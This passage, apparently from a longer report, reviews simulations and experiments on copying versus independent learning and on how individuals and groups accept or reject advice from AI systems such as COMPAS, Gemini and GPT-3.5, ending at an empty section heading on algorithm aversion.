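Rendell and colleagues compared the two strategies on their grid of simulated individuals, where pure copying had sometimes spread even though it lowered average fitness. Copiers next to individual learners got fresh information without having to learn it themselves and did better than anyone else, so copying advanced along the border between the two groups. Copiers farther from the border had only each other's outdated answers. In some runs where population size depended on fitness, the copiers took over and then died out.

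Critical learners avoided this outcome. When conditions were the same everywhere, they spread and raised average fitness, much as the earlier theory had predicted.

When conditions varied from place to place, individuals who investigated first won much more often. A neighbour's behaviour was frequently wrong for the copier's location, so critical learners often spent effort on copying and then had to investigate anyway. Copying first was typically better only when investigating took about ten times as much effort.

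Asking an AI often takes far less than a tenth of the effort of investigating, which favours asking first. The result still matters when answers depend on local circumstances. If an AI gives every tenant the same answer about notice periods, it will be right for some and wrong for others, who have to recognise that their case is different.

Pure copying could beat both kinds of checking when there were only a few possible behaviours and investigating was laborious and unreliable, because even a wrong behaviour was often close enough to the best one. Rendell and colleagues suggest pottery decoration as an example, since many designs are pleasing and all the available ones have already appealed to somebody.

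### When a good answer could be better

So far an answer has been either good enough or not, but much human knowledge improves in steps. A sharp stone works as a simple axe, but drilling a hole and adding a handle make it more effective and harder to copy. *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning* (Ehn and Laland, 2012) models solutions with any number of such steps. Pure copying again spread without raising average fitness, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

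Critical social learning does not evolve if every step adds the same benefit. In that case, if trying to improve a solution is worth the effort once, it is worth the effort every time, so there is no reason to ask whether the copied solution is already good enough. A better strategy is to copy first and then always try to improve the result, which Ehn and Laland call being an "individual refiner".

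If each further step adds less than the one before, critical learning can evolve, but its effect on the population depends on how many steps people require before they accept a solution. In one example, the paradox remained when learners accepted any solution with at least one step. Individuals did best by accepting solutions with three steps, whereas the population would have done best if everyone had required six. People stop too early because they must do the work of further improvement themselves, while much of the benefit goes to those who copy them later.

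The variables h and f cannot capture this limit. A programmer who accepts a clumsy but working program from an AI has not relied on a wrong answer. But if everyone does the same, and the next AI learns from their programs, nobody has contributed a better version.

### Sending people to the right source

Another approach is to improve the choice of source before anyone sees an answer. The simulation by Bhatt and colleagues reached 0.926 when an orchestrator directed agents to suitable sources. Perfect checking achieves about the same in the slow-changing world, but the two simulations differ too much for a close comparison.

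Bhatt and colleagues also tested orchestration with real people, using multiple-choice mathematics questions. In a pilot study, 20 participants working alone got about 80% of elementary questions right, 55% of high-school questions and 44% of college questions, or 60% overall. Another 80 participants could answer each question themselves or hand it to either a language model, Llama-3-70B, or a simulated human helper with the pilot group's average accuracy. The model scored 62% on elementary questions, 44% on high-school questions and 51% on college questions. Participants lost points for each handover and could not override the answer they received.

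| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Working alone (pilot study) | 60% |
| Free choice of when to hand over | 58% |
| Suggestions about when to hand over, and to whom | 61% |
| Suggestions, plus a forced handover after a mistake | 65.2% |

Free access to helpers did not improve results, although the AI was better than the average participant at college questions. The differences between the first three rows are small, and the pilot group was made up of different people. The last result is higher than the 62% expected if every question went to the source with the best average for its level. Better routing may therefore not fully explain the result, and Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the forced handovers made participants more alert.

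In another version of the study, participants could override the helper's answer after seeing it. Those who chose their helpers freely did better with this option than when they had to accept the answer. The study's highest accuracy came when participants had suggestions, forced handovers and the right to override.

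## What happens to accuracy when people learn from one another, and when algorithms join them?

If Rogers was right, people who can copy one another should end up no better off than people who learn everything alone. In *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, Kameda and Nakanishi tested this prediction on 300 students at Hokkaido University in Japan.

### Where is the rabbit?

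The students played a computer game in which a rabbit hid in one of two nests. The rabbit usually stayed in the same nest from one round to the next, but it moved in 20% of the 60 rounds. Each correct guess earned 30 yen. Players could also use a "search machine" that gave an unreliable clue, and someone who relied on the machine alone would be right about 67% of the time. Some students could search for free, while others paid 15 yen each time.

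Some students played alone. The rest played in groups of six, and in each round they saw the guesses three other members had made in the previous round. Players never saw where the rabbit had been. They saw only their total earnings, after every five rounds, and group members also saw one another's totals.

| | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Costly search: earnings | 841 yen | 878 yen |
| Costly search: correct rounds | 37.2 (62%) | 36.4 (61%) |
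| Free search: earnings | 1,211 yen | 1,264 yen |
| Free search: correct rounds | 40.4 (67%) | 42.1 (70%) |

Group members earned about 4% more than people playing alone, whether or not they had to pay for searching, but overall they were no more accurate.

When searching cost money, groups gained by searching less. The averages imply that a lone player paid for about 18 searches and a group member for about 14, a saving of 60 yen. Group members lost 24 yen of this through slightly less accurate guesses, which left them 36 yen ahead. When searching was free, the whole gain came from being right more often. This difference between the two conditions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the evidence that groups knew more when searching was free is only suggestive.

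Groups that had to pay therefore did better without knowing more. This helps people who both do the searching and bear the consequences of a wrong answer. Hospital patients bear only the consequences, so they would gain nothing.

A player who never searched and guessed at random would have been right in about half the rounds and earned about 900 yen, more than either set of students who paid to search. Searching seems to have been overpriced, and groups may have earned more partly because they searched less. Kameda and Nakanishi don't give this caution about the earnings.

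The groups behaved much as Rogers's model suggests. Their members searched less than lone players, and the gap widened over the game. Some members searched regularly, while others mostly relied on the searchers' findings. The share of searchers also became more similar across groups, as it would if each group were approaching an equilibrium.

Kameda and Nakanishi think the groups still earned more because Rogers's individual learners ignore everyone else, whereas a person who gets an unclear clue can fall back on what others have guessed. Boyd and Richerson had identified switching between the two kinds of learning as a way out of the paradox. Kameda and Nakanishi simulated populations that could switch, with search clues that were right 66% of the time. When searching lowered an agent's fitness by about 5% of what a right choice added, fewer than 5% of agents searched, compared with all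 of them in a population that couldn't copy. The population that could copy still had the higher average fitness. Its advantage was greatest when clues were moderately accurate and disappeared when they were perfect, because someone with a perfect clue doesn't need other people's guesses.

### When everyone else is out of date

Copying did little harm to accuracy in the rabbit game, but it can do great harm when the world changes suddenly. In *The experimental evolution of human culture*, Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022) asked 4,800 people online whether a screen of 80 dots had more blue or yellow dots. In pilot tests, people who saw the dots for one second were right more than 95% of the time. In the experiment, some participants saw the dots and others saw only earlier participants' answers.

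The researchers arranged participants into populations, each with 40 generations of 40 people. The majority colour switched every ten generations, so previously correct answers became wrong. In some populations, people who had seen earlier answers could also pay to look at the dots, which is a form of critical social learning. The table gives approximate accuracy for people who copied without looking at the dots.

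| What copiers could see | Just after a switch | One generation later | Nine generations later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier answer | 29% | 51% | 70% |
| 40 answers from the last generation | 11% | 18% | 90% |
| 120 answers from the last three generations | 11% | 15% | 89% |
| 40 answers, with the option to look | 19% | 44% | 93% |
| 120 answers, with the option to look | 21% | 34% | 93% |

Seeing more answers made copiers more accurate while the world was stable and less accurate just after it changed. Most people followed the majority very closely, even though those who saw many answers knew that the right colour could change. Someone who saw 36 votes for blue and 4 for yellow would almost always choose blue. That is sensible when the 36 are well informed, but it stops a new correct answer from spreading while few people hold it.

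People who saw a single earlier answer chose the opposite surprisingly often, on about 14% of trials. This usually made them wrong, but it also kept some minority answers in circulation, and these became right when the correct answer next switched.

Populations whose members could pay to look recovered faster. The table leaves out the people who looked, so copiers probably benefited from what others had seen. But that can't explain why copiers in these populations were already more accurate just after a switch, when every answer they could copy predated it. Morgan and colleagues recruited separate participants for these conditions, so the people may have differed.

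A correct answer earned one point, and looking deducted 0.15 points. People who looked were right about 95% of the time, so looking earned about 0.80 points on average and was better than copying only when copying was less than 80% accurate. In a stable world copying was 93% accurate, so people were right to look rarely. Just after a switch, nearly everyone should have looked, but a typical participant did so only 1% or 2% of the time. The rate peaked at 11% to 15% a generation or more later.

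People reacted late to a switch because their only warning was disagreement among earlier participants, and the first generation after a switch saw none. Unlike the agents in models of critical social learning, they had to guess whether a copied answer had failed, and this was hardest right after a switch, when it mattered most. People also differed widely, with 40% never paying to look and 10% paying on most trials.

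### Seeing an answer and seeing how it was made

A person who recognises a good answer may still be unable to use it. In *Social learners require process information to outperform individual learners*, Derex, Godelle and Raymond (2012) asked 120 people in France to design virtual fishing nets over 15 trials. A net's catch depended on its shape, its rope and the order in which the player had tied it together, but the order could not be seen in the finished net.

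Participants worked in groups of five. In some groups, members saw only one another's scores, while in others they could also inspect the finished nets or replay how a net had been built. People who could replay the construction scored significantly higher than everyone else. Those who could inspect only the finished nets did not score significantly higher than those who saw only scores (p = 0.16), but with eight groups in each condition, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

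Copying also made the nets within a group more alike, which can matter if the group later needs a different idea. But Derex and colleagues found no sign that groups had explored fewer possibilities while developing their nets.

An AI that returns only a finished answer is like the second kind of group, at least when the answer has to be adapted or rebuilt. People can copy a formula into a spreadsheet without knowing how it works, but they need to understand it to write a similar one next week or repair it when the data changes.

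### An algorithm in the chain

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) had people learn from an algorithm as well as from one another. Their 177 participants looked for the best route of eight moves through a network of six points. Each move won up to 140 points or lost up to 100, and the whole network was visible. Participants played in chains of eight. Each watched the previous player's route, saw its score and then had 15 seconds to enter a route of their own.

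The researchers created 800 networks and ran two chains on each, one made up entirely of people and one in which the second player was an algorithm. People tend to stop considering a route when they see a large loss on it, even if bigger gains follow. In half the networks, this habit lowered their scores. The algorithm had the opposite tendency. The researchers tuned it to match the average human score in a pilot study, so it performed about as well as a person but made different mistakes. During the chains, it replayed the previous player's route whenever its own would have scored less.

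In the networks where avoiding losses was a handicap, the person directly after the algorithm scored 31 points more than people at the same stage of a human-only chain. This was about eight times the usual improvement from one player to the next. The next person scored 13 points more, which could be chance, and later players had no advantage.

People copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's routes than from other people's routes with the same score. They seem to have disliked the routes themselves. In the human-only chains, too, people copied less from routes that included large losses. The difference can't have been algorithm aversion in the usual sense, because the players weren't told whether a person or an algorithm had gone before them.

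Copying a route exactly would have earned the same score, so no chain had to lose a good route. Players who abandoned a good route for a worse one were underrelying on it, even though they could see its score. Because each player saw only one predecessor, a good route that one person dropped was lost to everyone later in the chain unless someone found it again.

### When people keep what a machine has found

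A later experiment, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), had a more encouraging result. It used larger networks whose links became visible only as the player moved. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 points each. This could earn up to 2,650 points, compared with at most 2,000 for always taking the best immediate reward.

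A small machine-learning program reliably found this strategy after about five minutes of training, but people hardly ever did. The researchers set up 15 human-only populations, each with five generations of eight people. Of these 600 participants, one discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that person.

Another 15 populations had three machines among the eight players of the first generation and none after that. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves on four networks, repeated them, tried each network themselves and saw how their result compared. Then they solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from their solutions.

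In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people used the machines' strategy in every later generation. In the other six, at least one person learned it at first, but people later stopped using it. The estimated advantage over human-only populations was 405 points in the first generation of learners and 229 points in the last, so more than half of the benefit remained after three further rounds of copying between people. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each generation of learners could describe the strategy in writing, which suggests that many had understood it.

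This experiment differed from the 2022 one in several ways that probably helped. The machine was much better than people, not about equal to them, so its success was easy to see. Learners could choose whom to copy, and 87% of them picked the highest scorer available. They also practised, and they learned a general strategy instead of a single route. We can't tell from the two experiments which of these differences mattered most.

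The task's difficulty also fell within a fairly narrow range. In pilot studies, people found simpler strategies without help from a machine, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard for them to learn and pass on.

### Searching together for a word

In these two experiments the algorithm took part only once, near the beginning. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) had people and an AI take turns throughout. The players had to guess a hidden word, such as "compass" or "river". Each guess received a score for how close its meaning was to the hidden word, with about 202 points for the word itself. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round began with the best guess so far and its score.

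In some games, a different person played each round. In others, one person made all 100 guesses. In a third type, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model released in June 2025, played every round. In mixed games, each round was randomly assigned to a person or Gemini, and the people didn't know that an AI might be involved.

Mixed groups did best, and their best guess in a round averaged 88 points, compared with 65 for Gemini alone. They beat human groups, which beat people working alone. Mixed groups led human groups because they reached good guesses sooner, but the human groups had caught up by the last two rounds.

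When Gemini played alone, it guessed words close to the hint in 99% of rounds, whether the hint was good or bad, and only 37% of its guesses within a game were different words. People were more likely to try something unrelated when the hint scored badly. In mixed games, 58% of the guesses were different words, and Gemini did much better than when it played alone, because people kept giving it new places to search.

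People gained little from Gemini in return, individually scoring about the same in mixed groups as in human ones. The mixed groups' lead over human groups must therefore have come mainly from Gemini's rounds, which became productive once people had moved the search to a better area.

Li and colleagues checked whether any two different players would have done as well as people and Gemini together. Games shared by Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 73 points, compared with 65 and 64 when the models played alone. Variety among AIs therefore accounts for some of the benefit, but the mixture of people and Gemini did considerably better. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, which may not get stuck in the same way.

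This is complementarity in a group, although no one had to overrule anyone else. The game kept the best guess so far, so a player lost nothing by ignoring a poor hint and trying something else. In contrast, a group that has to commit to one answer is harmed if it replaces a good answer with a worse one.

### Who could test an answer before adopting it?

The experiments gave people very different means of evaluating a copied answer, which critical social learning depends on.

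| Experiment | Did people see how well an answer had scored? | Could they test it before relying on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit game (Kameda and Nakanishi) | No | Only against an unreliable clue |
| Blue and yellow dots (Morgan and colleagues) | No | In two of the five conditions, for a fee |
| Fishing nets (Derex and colleagues) | Yes | Only by using up one of 15 trials |
| Routes, 2022 (Brinkmann and colleagues) | Yes | The score was exact, but time was short |
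| Strategies, 2026 (Brinkmann and colleagues) | Yes, as an average | Yes, on four practice networks |
| Hidden word (Li and colleagues) | Yes | The score was exact |

The dots experiment comes closest to critical social learning as defined in the models, because people first saw an answer and then decided whether to pay for evidence of their own. But the answers they saw all came from other people. In the experiments with algorithms, people had little left to evaluate because the game attached a score to each answer or player.

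Simulations suggest that much depends on those scores. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, reports simulations of populations in which three machines made discoveries 1,000 times as readily as the other agents. When agents copied the best performer they could see, the population kept strategies that its human-like members would hardly ever have found. When they copied someone at random, the machines made no lasting difference. In the simulations for the 2026 version, good strategies also failed to spread when scores were very noisy or agents gave the scores too little weight.

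In the 2022 chains, people could see the scores but still gave up better routes because they disliked the losses along the way. Most AI advice comes without a score, so its users are more like the people copying answers about the dots, who had little to judge an answer by except whether others agreed.

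## Do groups judge AI advice better than individuals do?

Participants in the dots experiment could count earlier answers but could not ask anyone for reasons. When people talk before deciding, one may point out a detail the others missed or explain why a recommendation can't be right. If members notice different errors, the group should catch more wrong advice than any of them would alone.

### Two people in the cockpit

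*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested this with a simple flight simulator. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, press a button when they passed a landmark on a map, and respond when a gauge went into the red. A computerised aid announced landmarks and red gauge readings and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and six times recommended a response that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so anyone who checked them could spot the aid's errors.

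On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations, so they rejected only 46% of the wrong advice (h = 0.46). Pairs did no better than people flying alone on either measure.

Two people watching independently should have missed far fewer events. If each missed 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 out of six), both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. But the co-pilot, who helped to monitor the instruments while the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, also had to work through 75 multiplication problems. People may also try less hard when they share a task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, cites an earlier study in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when watching a screen for brief flashes.

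The aid's overall accuracy in the crew experiment is unclear. A similar aid was right about 88% of the time in a companion experiment with solo flyers. The crew experiment's aid made as many errors over half as many flights, so it was probably less accurate. In the solo experiment, people with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while people without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events. The events were therefore easy to notice, and people with the aid missed them because they were waiting for it to announce them.

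Skitka also tried to make the students more careful. Those who learned about the two kinds of error before they flew followed 2.59 wrong recommendations on average, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training. Telling students they must check every recommendation made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. No kind of training reduced the number of missed events. A parallel NASA simulation found the same kinds of error among pilots flying in pairs, but it included no solo pilots for comparison.

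### Talking until everyone agrees

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied groups that had to discuss each case until they agreed. The task was to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about a real defendant, such as age, current charge and earlier crimes. They also saw the prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that many US states have used to assess this risk.

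The researchers recruited 326 people online. Of these, 93 worked alone and the rest formed 92 groups, which discussed the cases in a text chat. Everyone first practised on eight cases and learned the outcomes, then judged six more without feedback. The researchers drew these six from a set of 30 cases, and COMPAS was right on 56.7% of that set. In a pilot study, people who judged the same 30 cases without COMPAS were right 47.5% of the time.

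| | Individuals with COMPAS | Groups with COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Wrong advice rejected (h) | 47% | 32% |
| Right advice rejected (f) | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups accepted more of COMPAS's advice than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The acceptance rate for right advice exceeded the rate for wrong advice by 10 percentage points among individuals and 8 among groups, so groups were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They differed mainly in response bias, meaning they were more willing to accept any COMPAS prediction.

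This had little effect on their accuracy, and the 2.5-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). In 100 typical cases, COMPAS would be right in about 57 and wrong in about 43. At the rates in the table, groups would get about 7.4 more answers right than individuals by accepting more of the right advice, and about 6.5 fewer by accepting more of the wrong advice. The two effects nearly cancel because COMPAS was wrong almost as often as it was right. Following such a program more closely brings a person's accuracy closer to the program's, and both individuals and groups finished within two points of COMPAS alone.

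If COMPAS had been right 90% of the time and the rates had stayed the same, groups would have gained 11.7 correct answers per 100 cases and lost only 1.5. People would probably treat a 90%-accurate program differently, so this isn't a prediction. But it means the observed result isn't evidence that groups gain nothing by following AI more often.

Pooling opinions explains only a small part of the extra agreement. If three people each rejected advice at the individual rates in the table, independently of one another, and the majority decided, they would agree with COMPAS about 63% of the time. The groups agreed with it 73% of the time. Discussing the cases, or having to agree, seems to have moved groups towards the program.

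### How COMPAS entered the discussion

The chat logs suggest how this happened. Many groups began by saying whether they agreed with COMPAS. The chat window always opened with the program's prediction, which encouraged them to start there. Some members cited the program to support a view they already held, and others brought up its prediction when nobody else had. Some groups never discussed the prediction.

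Groups also used COMPAS as a tiebreaker. In one group, a member thought a man charged with stealing a car might reoffend, but wasn't sure, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine", and the first gave way. This was attractive because the rules didn't let groups move on until everyone had chosen the same answer. Members also dropped out of many groups, leaving 43 of the 92 with only two people. A pair can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, so the program's prediction was an obvious way to finish.

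Groups overruled COMPAS most readily when one member was sure it was wrong. In one case, COMPAS predicted that a defendant would reoffend, and the first person to speak thought it could go either way. Another pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others agreed. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups accept AI advice when their members hold weak, conflicting opinions and reject it when someone holds a strong one.

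One exploratory result doesn't fit well with the idea that disagreement sends groups to the AI for an answer. The researchers identified 13 groups whose members had judged an earlier set of cases very differently. These groups agreed with COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other groups, and were no more accurate. With only 13 such groups, the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that disagreement can also make people look harder at a recommendation.

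When groups correctly overruled COMPAS, their members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did the same (p = 0.047). Unlike someone deciding alone, a group member who rejects an AI's advice has at least one colleague who agrees. This could matter in a workplace where people must defend their overrides, but it did not lead groups to overrule COMPAS more often when its advice was wrong.

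Groups' accuracy also differed less between Black and white defendants. Individuals were right about 48% of Black defendants and 62% of white defendants, while groups were right about 57% and 59%. This is surprising because groups followed COMPAS more, and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for Black defendants. Groups and individuals did not differ reliably on several other measures of fairness.

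The experiment had no groups working without COMPAS, so it can't show whether the program helped or harmed group decisions. Condorcet's theorem gives little reason to expect groups without the program to do well, because the people in the pilot study were right less than half the time.

### Groups that solved logic puzzles

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about groups. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles with four possible answers each. Twenty-two students worked alone with an AI, and the others worked with it in groups of four. The paper mentions six groups, but its statistics fit seven.

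The AI was a mock chatbot whose answers and explanations the researchers had written in advance. It was right on 13 of the 19 puzzles, or 68%. Its first nine answers were all correct, so participants had good reason to trust it before it got six of the last ten wrong.

Everyone had a minute to answer each puzzle privately before seeing the AI's answer. People working alone then had two minutes with the AI. Some groups also saw the AI's answer at this point and had two minutes to discuss it. Other groups discussed the puzzle for a minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the AI's answer and had another minute to reach a final decision.

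| | Private answers, pooled | After discussion, before AI advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that saw the advice before discussion | 58% | – | 79% |
| Groups that discussed first | 50% | 58% | 75% |
| Individuals with the AI | – | – | 69% |
| AI alone | – | – | 68% |

Individuals ended up no better than the AI, while groups did better than both. Groups also showed less automation bias, the researchers' term for abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

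These results rest on very few groups. If there were seven, they gave 102 correct answers out of 133, compared with 91 if they had always followed the AI. Neither kind of group beat the AI by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.11 for groups that saw the advice first and p = 0.30 for those that discussed first). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the tests seem to treat every answer as independent, although each group gave 19. One group with an unusually good puzzle solver could have produced much of the lead. If three groups saw the advice first, as the statistics imply, four more correct answers from one of them would raise the average of all three by 7 percentage points.

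Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with other people improved performance more than anything else, but in their groups that discussed first, the larger improvement came after the AI's advice arrived. Pooling the members' private answers, with more weight for confident ones, would have produced 38 errors. Discussion reduced these to 32, and the final round, when the AI's answer was available, reduced them to about 19. The final round also gave the groups another minute to talk, so the AI may not account for all of that improvement.

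The groups reached 58% without AI and 75% after seeing its advice, a comparison that the COMPAS experiment lacked. For these puzzles, at least, the AI seems to have added something that discussion had not.

### Advice before or after the discussion?

There are good arguments for showing a group the AI's answer before it discusses the problem, and for showing it afterward. If members see the answer first, they may spend their time debating it and never consider another. If they discuss the problem first, they may become attached to their own answer and dismiss good advice.

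The puzzle experiment doesn't settle the question. Groups that saw the advice first finished 4 points ahead, but their private answers had started 8 points better. The groups that discussed first improved slightly more, by 25 points compared with 21. The groups also differed in more than the order of events, because those that discussed first had only one minute to consider the AI's answer, while the others had two.

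Groups that discussed first were less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. One would expect both results if discussion makes people more committed to their answer, right or wrong. Natali and colleagues suggest that groups united behind their own answers and gave too little weight to the AI.

However, the two kinds of group are not fully comparable, because the researchers measured their starting answers differently. They used the answer agreed in discussion for groups that discussed first, and the pooled private answers, which nobody in the group had seen or defended, for the others. People may give up a pooled answer more easily simply because they never agreed on it.

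In both versions, people wrote down their own answers before seeing the AI's, so the experiment compares two ways of using advice after a private judgment. It doesn't test what happens when a group sees the advice before anyone has thought about the problem, as in the COMPAS experiment.

### Why did the two experiments disagree?

The most important difference may be whether people could prove an answer right. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others the steps, so one member may be enough to correct the whole group. But nobody can prove from eight facts that a particular defendant will reoffend. A member who is right has no better argument than one who is wrong, so the group has to settle the disagreement some other way, such as by following the AI.

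The form of the advice may have added to this difference. The mock chatbot explained its answers, so a group could find the faulty step in a wrong one. COMPAS gave only a prediction. When the researchers asked which facts influenced its predictions most, both individuals and group members gave answers that were almost unrelated to the truth.

In the cockpit experiment, pairs followed as many wrong recommendations as people flying alone, even though a glance at the gauges would have exposed every one. This suggests that having proof available isn't enough for a pair to catch errors. The co-pilots were busy with multiplication, whereas all the members in the puzzle experiment worked on the same problem and had time set aside to discuss it. A second person can correct an error only if they look at the evidence and have a chance to speak.

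Answering privately before the discussion may also have protected the puzzle groups, because it made students' disagreement with the AI visible. Members of the COMPAS groups saw the prediction together with the facts of the case, so some may never have formed an independent opinion.

The AI's accuracy explains only part of the conflict. Following an AI that is 68% accurate raises a group's score more than following one that is 57% accurate, but this doesn't explain why groups would be better than individuals at resisting the AI's errors.

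Part of the disagreement may come from which cases the researchers counted, a choice that also mattered in the ECG study. Chiang and colleagues counted all cases of wrong advice, while Natali and colleagues' measure of automation bias covers only cases in which people had the right answer before seeing the advice. The experiments could therefore have produced opposite results even if their groups behaved similarly.

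The COMPAS experiment's finding that groups followed the AI more than individuals did is firmer than the puzzle result, because the experiment had far more groups. It applies most directly to tasks in which people are poor judges and can't check the answer. The puzzle result is plausible for problems whose answers people can show to be correct, but it needs repeating with many more groups. A better test would give the same groups both kinds of problem, with an equally accurate AI for each.

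### An AI that argues with the advice

Groups sometimes ask one member to act as devil's advocate and argue against the prevailing view. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that a person in this role may sound insincere and risk losing the group's acceptance. A language model does not face the second risk because it has no standing in the group.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, as a devil's advocate. They asked 120 groups to predict reoffending with advice from RiskComp, a program of their own. They had deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier crimes out of its training data. On the cases in the experiment, RiskComp was right 37.5% of the time for these defendants and 62.5% of the time for everyone else,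 or about 56% overall.

Each person made a private prediction, saw RiskComp's prediction and joined a group discussion. Members could then change their predictions, and the majority decided. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 argued against either RiskComp or the group's initial majority. In some of these groups, it raised three objections at the start and posted nothing more. In the rest, it took part throughout, classifying each message a member wrote and challenging those that contained an argument for the view it was meant to oppose.

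Of the four versions of the advocate tested, only the interactive one that argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points at most. The evidence is weak (p = 0.047), and testing four versions gave the researchers four chances to find a result like this by luck.

The main reason for trying the advocates was to reduce the acceptance of wrong advice, but none did so significantly. The interactive advocate helped mostly with the kinds of defendants included in RiskComp's training data. It made no reliable difference for the kinds missing from that data, where RiskComp was less accurate than a coin toss and groups most needed to overrule it. GPT-3.5 had no information about RiskComp's training, so it couldn't warn anyone about those cases in particular.

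An advocate that always opposes the AI also doesn't indicate when the AI is wrong, because it objects to both right and wrong advice. If people gave in to its objections, they would reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. It can help them tell the two apart only by making them examine the case more closely. There is some sign of this in the discussions, which were about 200 words longer in groups whose interactive advocate argued against RiskComp. The advocate asked people to consider all the facts and state their assumptions, but it also repeated itself and asked for information that nobody had, and some participants began to ignore or mock it.

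Members of the groups that became more accurate rated their own performance lower than members of any other groups did. They also rated the information from their teammates as less useful than people without an advocate did (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4). Constant argument may have made them doubt themselves and one another. An organisation that chooses tools by staff preference might therefore reject one that improves accuracy.

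The experiment didn't include individuals working alone, so it can't show whether an advocate would make groups better than individuals at judging advice. The results also may not hold for current models, which can follow a long discussion far better than GPT-3.5 and might raise stronger objections. Stronger objections could also do more harm when the advice they oppose is right.

### An AI that runs the discussion

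A language model can also help a group without recommending an answer or opposing one. Groups often make poor decisions because their members discuss what they all know and never mention what only one of them knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the shared information points to the wrong choice and members must combine their private information to find the right one. A group with this problem will also struggle to overrule an AI, because the one member who has evidence against its advice may not share it.

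In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best candidate for a job. Without help, 32.6% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 56.5% when a language model guided the discussion. The model raised success whether it wrote to the whole group or sent private messages to each member.

An earlier and larger experiment found no such benefit. Alsobay, Rothschild and Hofman (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 groups to choose a city for a sporting event. Some had no facilitator, some received a single reminder to share information, and others had a human or OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. Facilitation led people to share more of what they knew but had no significant effect on their final choices.

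The groups in the 2025 experiment were larger, averaging about five members, which may have made it harder to pool each person's private information. Differences in the tasks or in the instructions to the models could also explain the different results. The weakness of GPT-4o is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the human facilitators did not significantly improve the decisions either.

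## Why do people reject correct AI advice and accept incorrect advice?

People working alone with COMPAS often rejected its correct predictions (underreliance) and accepted its incorrect ones (overreliance). Researchers have mostly explained these errors separately, attributing underreliance to algorithm aversion and overreliance to automation complacency.

### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

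*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" and reported five experiments with 2,367 people. Each participant chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The human forecasts were the participant's own in four experiments and someone else's in the fifth. In three of the experiments, participants used facts from real applications to predict how well business school students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers.

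In four of the experiments, the researchers varied what people saw before choosing. Some saw the results of the model's earlier forecasts, some saw the results of a human's forecasts, and others saw both or neither.

The model's estimates of a student's position were off by about 22 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for people's estimates, and its errors in ranking the states were about half as large as theirs. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who saw both the model's results and the human's, 83% of whom saw the model do better.

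In the first experiment, people who had seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at 2.5 to 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among those who had not. Seeing a human make larger mistakes than the model lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four experiments.

The difficulty of the task probably contributed, because when outcomes are hard to predict, even the best available forecaster looks poor to anyone who expects it to be right. The bonus rewarded forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth. Judging by the first experiment's payments, the model came that close about 18% of the time and people about 14%, so someone who watched 15 of the model's forecasts would have seen about 12 misses.

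Participants made a single choice between their own forecasts and the model's for all the forecasts that counted towards the bonus, so those who chose their own gave up the model's good forecasts along with its bad ones. The experiments therefore measure response bias, but not how well people distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

### A little control restores use

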